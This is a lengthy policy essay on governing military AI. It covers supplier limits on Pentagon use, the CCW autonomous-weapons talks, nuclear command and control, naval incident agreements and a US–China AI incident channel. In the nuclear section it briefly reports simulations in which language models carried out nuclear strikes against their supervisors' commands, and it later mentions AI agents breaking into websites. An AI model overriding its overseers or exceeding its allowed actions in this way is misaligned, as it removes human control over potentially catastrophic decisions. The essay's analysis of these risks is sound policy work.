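One objection to company limits is that Congress should fix bad laws, because voters can remove a president who misuses force but not the head of an AI company. If Anthropic may forbid the use of its AI in autonomous weapons, another supplier may forbid the use of its AI to defend an ally whose government it dislikes. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor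 supplying a vital tool while keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the tool will do.

That distinction seems right, and it partly helps Anthropic. A company that states its limits before the sale and offers to leave is declining business, and the government can then buy elsewhere. Lin made the same point in March when she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The democratic argument justifies ending the contract, but not forbidding every defence contractor to buy Claude for unrelated work.

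Withdrawal in wartime is a more serious danger. If a supplier cut off a model that a headquarters used to check missile warnings, commanders would have less information when they needed it most, and the withdrawal could contribute to escalation. The risk is mainly with models hosted in a supplier's cloud. A contract could reduce it by requiring several months' notice, enough to switch to another product. Hegseth's order gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch.

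Company limits are also weak because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. If four companies could each provide a suitable model, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing a certain use, the chance that all four would refuse would be about 41% (0.8^4). Companies watch each other, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Hegseth's remark about vendors who had raised no such concerns suggests that the chance was already low. A limit restrains the Pentagon most when the supplier is hard to replace, but that is also when officials have the strongest reason to break it.

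### What NSPM-11 leaves of the safeguard

Trump signed NSPM-11 in June, while both lawsuits were under way. Together with the "any lawful use" policy and the D.C. Circuit's ruling, its bar on suppliers blocking military AI or changing it without approval limits all three methods:

- **Contract terms.** A company can still propose restrictions, but Pentagon policy is to reject any that go beyond the law, and repeated attempts could cost the company its contracts.
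- **Model behaviour.** A company can still train a model before delivery. If it trains in refusals that the Pentagon has not accepted, it risks a designation like Anthropic's.
- **Control of access.** A company can host a model, but it may not be able to use that position to stop a lawful operation.

OpenAI's agreement predates the memorandum by three months and may conflict with it. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters. If it tightened a filter and the model stopped helping with a strike, officials could say it had blocked the system or modified it without approval. A small correction that made the model more accurate would probably be acceptable, at least if the government knew about it. Cases in between are harder to judge because the same software may filter out both unreliable answers and unwelcome tasks.

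AI companies can still try to limit military use, mainly by sharing information about their models or refusing to sell them. A company that discovered during a war that its model misread a common type of civilian vehicle could at least warn the Pentagon. Companies can also publish the tasks their models fail at, give the results to military testers and recommend against certain uses. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, so an official who ignored a documented failure would also be ignoring the memorandum. These warnings are useful, but the Pentagon alone decides whether to act on them, and its independent testing office has lost half its staff. A company that refuses to sell keeps its own model out of a weapon, but the Pentagon can use a competitor's instead.

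### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, the companies police themselves, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its reported terms call for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

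Those terms concern how companies manage their own development, not what armed forces may do with a model. Any benefit for military safety would therefore be indirect. For example, an auditor might find a fault in a model that the Pentagon also buys, and the company might correct it before delivery. But the accord would not require the Pentagon to read the auditor's findings or wait for the correction. Signing the accord also did not end Anthropic's exclusion from defence work.

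## What have states agreed about autonomous weapons and military AI?

Although the Pentagon can avoid one company's limits by buying from another, international humanitarian law binds its forces no matter who built the software. States broadly agree that this law covers military AI, but they have not agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they gave their experts two more years to develop an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Some states have also endorsed voluntary declarations that cover more kinds of military AI than autonomous weapons, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the latest one.

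### The law that already applies

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the three rules of humanitarian law that matter most for autonomous weapons are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military targets. If a weapon confuses ambulances with troop carriers, an army therefore can't lawfully use it on a road that both use.

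Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon must make this judgment in advance, without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit or when. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as rechecking a target or canceling the attack. The longer a weapon searches by itself, the more out of date the commander's original checks become.

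These three rules bind every state as customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as legally required. The duty to review new weapons, in Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol, is less universal. China, Russia, Britain and France have joined the protocol, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not. Members review their own weapons and don't have to publish the results, so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are.

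### Why a lawful attack can still escalate

Humanitarian law limits whom an army may attack and how much civilian harm it may cause. Sparing civilians can ease the pressure to retaliate, but the law does not require an army to consider how the enemy will react. Suppose two countries are fighting a limited war over an island, and an autonomous missile destroys a radar on the enemy's mainland. If no civilians are nearby, the strike could comply with humanitarian law. But the enemy may have assumed that its mainland was off limits, and may escalate in response.

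The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A state that defends itself must keep its response necessary and proportionate. But each government initially decides for itself whether an attack has happened, so one that mistakes a drone's navigation fault for an attack may believe that the Charter allows it to respond with force.

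### How the CCW decides

The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a framework to which states add protocols on specific weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. As CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* notes, any deal is therefore likely to be limited to what the most reluctant states will accept. But the consensus rule also gives the states that build the most advanced weapons a reason to take part, because nobody can outvote them.

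The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts were to draft the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

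The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the work in September at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group adopted its report by consensus early on 5 September 2026, but the official date is 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described the text as non-binding.

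### What the experts agreed

The group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how the elements work, although delegates changed parts of it before adopting the final version. The draft bans some weapons and uses outright and regulates the rest. States may not:

- use autonomous weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law
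- use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires
- direct these weapons at civilians or civilian objects.

Most of this restates existing law, which already bars armies from using weapons they cannot use lawfully. The second ban is the most useful for AI, because AI systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions.

For the remaining weapons, the draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures that states "should" take to provide it:

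- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement, including through learning while in use
- make sure that people can switch the weapon off in time, or that it can disable itself
- restrict the weapon to military objects.

The draft also calls for realistic testing, legal reviews after major modifications, steps to counter automation bias, and investigations of incidents that may have broken the law.

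Although the drafters wanted to protect civilians, some of these measures would also reduce the risk of escalation. A limit on where a drone can operate could keep a faulty one from crossing a border. A limit on the number of attacks would reduce the harm from a flaw that many weapons share. If 50 drones had the same flaw and each could attack only twice before a person had to approve more, they could make at most 100 wrong attacks without that approval.

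### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The agreed definition depends on what a weapon can do. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said for the record before the report's adoption that the designers' purpose doesn't matter. A drone that soldiers usually steer by hand would therefore count if it could also find and attack targets by itself.

He also explained an exception for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have identified. This exception closely resembles the distinction in Directive 3000.09 between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, which may have made the definition easier for the United States to accept.

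The definition leaves out software that proposes targets to a person. An army could comply with every element and still use a system like Maven to choose a thousand targets a day, as long as someone approved each attack.

### What the final text lost

Several states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes that weakened the final text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Delegates removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the text's scope from all international law to international humanitarian law.

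Some of these cuts matter for escalation. A commander can't add an off switch to a missile in the field, so designers have to include one. Explainability and traceability would help a state show that a mistaken attack was an accident. The narrower scope also appears to leave out the UN Charter, whose rules on using force bear more directly on escalation than humanitarian law does.

States also disagreed about human control. In 2025 the United States objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of existing law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. American diplomats argued that states understood such terms differently and that the group should instead spell out existing legal duties and specific measures. Their concern was reasonable, because two armies could promise "human control" and mean very different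 things. But the cuts to the final text removed some of the detail that would have clarified the term.

Delegates called the final standard "control and human judgment". The new word order may change the meaning, because "human" no longer clearly describes "control".

Some states also qualified their agreement. Turkey said that words such as "must" only reflected duties each state already had, and that the text did not require constant direct human control. It did not want the group's work ever to become the basis for a binding instrument. Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on the European law blog EJIL:Talk!, questions in its title whether the states reached consensus without agreement.

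### The November conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November. These conferences happen only every five years. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

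Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the CCW, about 55% of its members. By the conference, around 100 states supported negotiations, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency. Under majority voting, the seven countries would probably have won.

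The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Russia had told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applied in full, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm the law is meant to prevent. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the Guardian, accuses Russia of dragging out the talks. The report also lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, although Ukrainian forces rely heavily on drones.

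Russia's argument about harm may be right, but it is unproven. A weapon that recognises tanks better than a frightened soldier might kill fewer civilians. That would be a reason to permit such a weapon after testing, but not a reason to oppose a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can limit.

Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. They must also consider whether existing law needs further development, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

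Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts have progressed from listing elements to developing an instrument, but if they recommend a binding protocol in 2028, any state that objected this time can object again.

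The instrument's contents will matter as much as its legal force. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and for limiting the others to targets that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a house becomes a lawful target only if, for instance, soldiers are using it. Software may recognise a tank from its shape, but for the house it would need to identify what people are doing there, which could change within minutes.

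### The vote in New York

In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, known as the First Committee, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. All 193 UN members belong to the committee, so the other 25 must have abstained or not voted. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), North Korea boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system shortly before the Geneva conference.

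The resolution is not binding, and it does not prove that 163 states want a treaty. The ICRC describes it as a call "to negotiate an instrument", which a state could support while hoping for a non-binding one. That may help explain why only about 100 states supported binding rules in Geneva, though another reason may be that many UN members don't belong to the CCW.

The size of the vote suggests that states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority, or a group of willing states can meet by itself. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, in The Straits Times, reports that in den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed. Campaigners can point to the 1997 landmine ban as a precedent, since governments negotiated it outside the CCW.

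A breakaway treaty could be stricter because no state could veto it, and it might shame some of the states that stayed out. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and several European members have recently left it because they fear Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without the major military powers would do little to prevent escalation between them.

### Voluntary declarations

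The United States announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It applies to all military AI, including decision-support systems. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to:

- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, such as weapons
- test systems rigorously throughout their lives
- train users to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias
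- build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The US government presented it as an extension of Directive 3000.09. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the declaration, but it decided to rescind NSM-25's detailed rules on testing and training, which fits poorly with the declaration's promises. Other endorsers can do little except complain.

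A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced similar texts. The United States and China both endorsed the first, a 2023 call to action with 57 signatories. The United States endorsed the second in 2024, but China did not. Neither country signed the 2026 commitment, according to the summary of Tsagas (2026) in *Fears of Helping the Enemy Are Blocking International Agreements on AI*.

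Tsagas compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals would be safer if both limited their weapons, but each fears being the only one to do so. A promise doesn't remove that fear, and even a binding treaty might not. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an army could switch a drone from human approval to full autonomy with a software update that no satellite would detect.

Fear of falling behind a rival doesn't justify rejecting every shared rule. An army that gives up autonomous attacks when the enemy jams its communications may lose a battle, but one that tests its weapons and can switch them off benefits even if its rival does neither. For example, better testing and correction of the Patriot missile system might have saved allied aircrews in 2003, whatever the Iraqi army did.

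### What China, Russia and Britain say

China supports developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, and it welcomed the September report. In a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal and indiscriminate systems that operate without any human control, cannot be stopped and learn beyond what people expect. If the ban covers only weapons with all of these features, China would give up very little, because few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop. This may explain how China can favour prohibitions in Geneva while developing military AI at home.

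Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying humanitarian law but wants each state to choose its own form of control. Russia could then count an officer's approval of a mission as human control, even if the officer gave it hours before the weapon chose its targets. Russia reportedly uses Lancet drones with advanced autonomous targeting, but how much people are involved in the final decisions is unclear.

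Britain's 2022 policy requires human involvement suited to the circumstances whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials were considering relaxing the rules. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described the idea as lifting a requirement that humans always choose targets.

Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. In.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of the interview, reports that he also said this did not contradict government policy. He may have been right about the wording, because "appropriate" human involvement could mean approving each target or only setting limits beforehand. Britain could therefore let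 AI select targets without rewording its policy.

Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that a new government has since increased Britain's ambitions for military AI. After the November conference, Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, told Parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force. This requirement does not specify how closely they must supervise a weapon.

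In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry can't show whether AI has made its targeting safer or more dangerous.

### How the two approaches compare

| | CCW talks | Political Declaration and REAIM summits |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia | 58 states endorsed the declaration by late 2024, without China or Russia; the United States and China did not sign the 2026 summit text |
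| Subject | Weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator | Military AI in general, including decision-support systems |
| Precision | An agreed definition and some specific measures, but a vague standard of human control | Broad promises, such as "appropriate" safeguards |
| Enforcement | None for the elements; a protocol could bind the states that joined it, but cheating would be hard to detect | Only damage to a state's reputation |

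The CCW is the better forum for limiting escalation because its members include rival states. But the declaration's scope is more suitable, since it also covers AI systems that can widen a war without firing anything, for example by giving a commander bad advice. Neither has produced a binding rule for targeting software.

Both approaches also deal mainly with how each state builds and uses its own systems. Even a drone that an army has tested thoroughly and supervises closely could attack the wrong ship, and the army would then have to explain the mistake to a neighbouring state. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September is not part of either approach.

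## What could stop an AI incident between nuclear powers from escalating?

After a weapon hits the wrong ship, the two governments need to find out what happened before one of them retaliates. Nuclear powers have dealt with this problem since the 1960s with hotlines, notifications and rules for how their forces behave near each other. Most of these could also work for AI systems, though some would need rewriting. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it is unclear whether the channel works yet.

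### Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, people, networks and procedures that a government uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. AI could enter at four stages:

- In warning, software could classify what satellites and radars detect and estimate where missiles will land.
- In planning, it could draft strike options and predict how the enemy would respond to each.
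- In communication, it could route messages around damaged links, check that orders are genuine and summarise reports for leaders.
- In launch, it could turn an order into instructions for the weapons or, in the extreme case, give the order itself.

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union came close to fully automating nuclear retaliation with Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders to missiles if a nuclear strike had cut off the country's leaders. Officers in a bunker apparently still had to approve the launch. Language models look like a poor choice for launch decisions. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which models carried out nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.

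American plans use AI mainly in the earlier stages. JADC2, the Pentagon strategy that connects nuclear command with other military networks, has three pillars: sense, make sense and act. Fujimoto and Benz say AI belongs mostly to "make sense".

A rule that only a person may order a launch doesn't protect against errors at these earlier stages. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. After detection and assessment, an American president might have ten minutes or less to decide. The president would see a conclusion, such as "200 missiles, arriving in 18 minutes", and a short list of options that assume it is true. If the warning software was wrong and the summary left out an analyst's doubts, even a careful president could make a terrible decision.

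An error can enter a warning system between the sensors and the command posts, as happened in the United States on 3 June 1980. Screens at US command posts showed Soviet missiles on their way, and bomber crews started their engines. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. A faulty computer chip had put 2s in place of zeros in the messages that the warning centre sent out. Officers checked with the centre because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts.

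AI that reconciled conflicting reports before officers saw them might have removed the clue that exposed the fault. A useful safeguard would therefore let officers also see the sensor data without going through the same software.

### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises cover different parts of the chain.

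| Commitment | Key wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use | Policy, which a later president can change |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Policy |
| Joint US, British and French paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, 2022 | "Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
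| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "The need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political promise |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statute, but a statement of policy with no penalty |
| NSM-25 framework, 2024 | Agencies may not remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use | Ended in June 2026 |

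The word "informing" extends the American, British and French promise to warning and planning, so a person must stay involved in those steps too. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could automate its entire warning system without violating the statement. Russia did not join either text.

The 2025 act falls in between, since it mentions the president's decisions, the working of the weapons and the validation of orders, but not early warning. Because it is a statute, it remained in force after NSM-25 ended, but it states policy without banning any particular system or cutting off money for it. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2023 that would have barred spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems, but that Congress did not pass it.

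The United States has also dropped a promise about nuclear weapons from its Political Declaration on military AI. The first version, from February 2023, contained a sentence on human control much like the one in the joint paper, but the version that other states began endorsing that November left it out.

The newest and vaguest promise came out of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "superintelligence", is the administration's term for AI. He added that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The promise covers much more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports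 that no written statement after the talks included it.

China's public account is more cautious. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times that doesn't mention military decisions. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would count as human involvement or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack. If approving the operation is enough, the Pentagon could keep the promise and still build the systems in its new targeting doctrine, in which AI starts actions while people monitor it.

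### The first hour after a mistake

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. In a hypothetical case, an armed American uncrewed boat in the South China Sea mistakes a Chinese frigate for an attacker and fires a missile that kills 20 sailors. Another 30 boats in the area run the same software. The Chinese commander doesn't know whether more missiles are coming, and the American officers on shore may not yet know that the boat has fired.

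Agreed zones would help mainly before a shot is fired. If the two navies had agreed to keep armed uncrewed boats at least 20 nautical miles from each other's warships, a boat travelling at 30 knots would need 40 minutes to cross that distance (20 ÷ 30 × 60), long enough for someone to notice and call it back. But a missile flying at 500 knots would cross it in under two and a half minutes, so a zone smaller than the range of the boat's weapons gives little protection.

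A zone would also help the Chinese commander interpret the attack. One boat inside the line and 30 outside it would look more like a fault than 31 boats closing in together would. This would not prove a fault, since a government planning a limited attack could send one boat on purpose.

In the first few minutes, the American officers could help most by stopping the other 30 boats, so that the same flaw doesn't cause a second attack. Chinese radar operators could also watch the boats turn away, which is more convincing than a message because the Americans give up the chance to follow up the strike.

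Stopping uncrewed boats requires a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. Designers could program each boat to hold its fire and go home if it loses contact. But an enemy could then disable the whole fleet with a jammer, so commanders might want to switch this feature off during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous. Ballistic missiles are worse because nobody can recall them after launch. As far as is publicly known, the American and Russian missiles on duty carry no device for destroying them in flight.

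The United States could send an incident notification within perhaps 15 minutes, using a short message format both sides had agreed on beforehand. It would give the time, place and type of system, report that the other boats had stopped, and promise more information by a set time. It would not need to explain the fault in this message, because finding the cause could take engineers weeks, and a wrong explanation in the first hour would make later ones harder to believe.

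In a real case of this kind, though one that did not involve AI, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. The two countries avoided a crisis mainly because Pakistan waited. If an incident killed 20 sailors, two days of silence would probably be far too long.

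A notification also has to reach the people monitoring for launches. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell into the sea.

A hotline would become more useful later in the hour, once leaders had something to tell each other. The United States and the Soviet Union opened one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. It carried text instead of speech, which gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding.

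A hotline works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A leader who suspects an attack was deliberate may refuse to talk in protest. An automatic notification could still get through, because the other side would only have to read it.

### What the Incidents at Sea Agreement achieved

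The closest precedent for rules on uncrewed weapons comes from Cold War navies. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships often shadowed and blocked each other, and sometimes collided. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker scraped against two Soviet warships in two days.

The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It didn't limit the number of ships or the weapons they carried, only how their crews behaved:

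- Ships watching the other side's ships had to keep far enough away to avoid the risk of collision.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Ships had to signal their intentions when they manoeuvred close together.
- Each navy had to warn of dangerous activities on the high seas, normally three to five days ahead.
- The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

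Reasonable evidence suggests that the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". The annual meetings also continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 damaged many other contacts. But relations between the two countries were already improving in 1972, so the agreement may not explain all of the drop.

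The agreement helped prevent incidents caused by carelessness or showing off, because neither navy wanted to lose a ship that way. It could do little when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea. In April 2016 Russian jets repeatedly flew very close to the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic, in what American officials called simulated attacks.

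Its wording also leaves out uncrewed craft, because it defines a warship partly by its crew and covers only "manned" aircraft. A new agreement would have to include them and adapt some of the old rules. Sailors can see a gun turn towards them, for example, but may not be able to tell when a drone has selected them as a target. If the agreement banned pointing a targeting radar at the other side's vessels, breaches would be easier to detect. The ban would also interrupt the chain reaction between two navies' automated boats described earlier, in which the second boat's radar led the first to start jamming.

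Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military AI, proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" along these lines in 2021. Under the 1972 text, navies could count on having somebody to talk to. An uncrewed boat has no captain, so under the new agreement each navy would have to name an officer on duty who could answer for its boats and stop them.

### The US–China incident channel

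After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced that they had agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026".

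The US-China communication channel for AI incidents had no announced starting date, and the two sides had not settled which incidents would justify using it or what information each would share, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

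The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that both governments had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but a conversation between presidents can't settle who sends an alert, to whom and in what form.

The channel also grew out of trade diplomacy. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. They can get their presidents' attention, but neither commands any forces. An alert about the boat in the example would have to pass quickly from economic officials to a fleet commander, and nobody has publicly explained how it would.

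Experts who spoke to VOA expect the channel to deal mainly with civilian accidents. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, consultant Paul Triolo suggests an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

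Triolo also points out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires big AI companies to report serious incidents. US deregulation could weaken warnings between governments, because Washington can't tell Beijing about a runaway agent if the company hasn't told Washington. The problem is smaller for weapons, since the Pentagon doesn't need a company to tell it that one of its own boats has fired.

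The Chinese and US militaries have their own contacts, which are older and deal more directly with the danger. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026) reports that they held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai they reviewed how well both sides had followed their existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The article does not mention AI or uncrewed craft, but the talks would be a natural place to add them.

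Progress has been slow even on agreements that don't involve AI. The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but differing views within the US administration have delayed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

Russia is part of a much looser arrangement. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders signed a declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and they announced no arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

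### Why software is hard to verify

Nuclear weapons treaties worked partly because inspectors could check compliance by taking measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the reading even if they didn't trust each other at all.

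Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside a model, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector with a full copy of a targeting model might still be unable to predict what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

Inspection would also be risky for the state that allowed it, because a rival who studied its targeting software could learn how to fool that software. The state could also replace the software after the inspectors left. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, could show that two copies match without revealing what they contain. But inspectors would still have to confirm that the weapon was running that copy, and a match would not show that the software was safe.

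States can check compliance with rules on visible behaviour without knowing how an AI makes its decisions. If an uncrewed boat must stay 20 miles away, the other navy can check the distance with its own radar and doesn't need to know why the boat kept its distance. States can also check compliance with rules on hardware. Two states could agree never to put nuclear warheads on uncrewed boats or aircraft, and inspectors could check for warheads by measuring neutrons, as they did with the Soviet SS-20 missile.

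Sealed records could help after an accident. A navy could have each AI-controlled boat log its sensor data and orders, and could send the rival navy a digital fingerprint of the log every hour. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents. If a boat fired by mistake, the navy could share the log for that hour, and the rival could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it since. The log could still have been false from the start, but a government would have to plan that deception before the attack.

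Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal AI arms control and that confidence-building measures are more promising in the near term. They also discuss a harsher proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. States would not have to hand over code for inspection. But a government would have to guess how close its rival was to dominance, and sabotaging a data centre that also served the rival's armed forces could look like the start of a war.

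## Do lighter or voluntary rules make escalation more likely?

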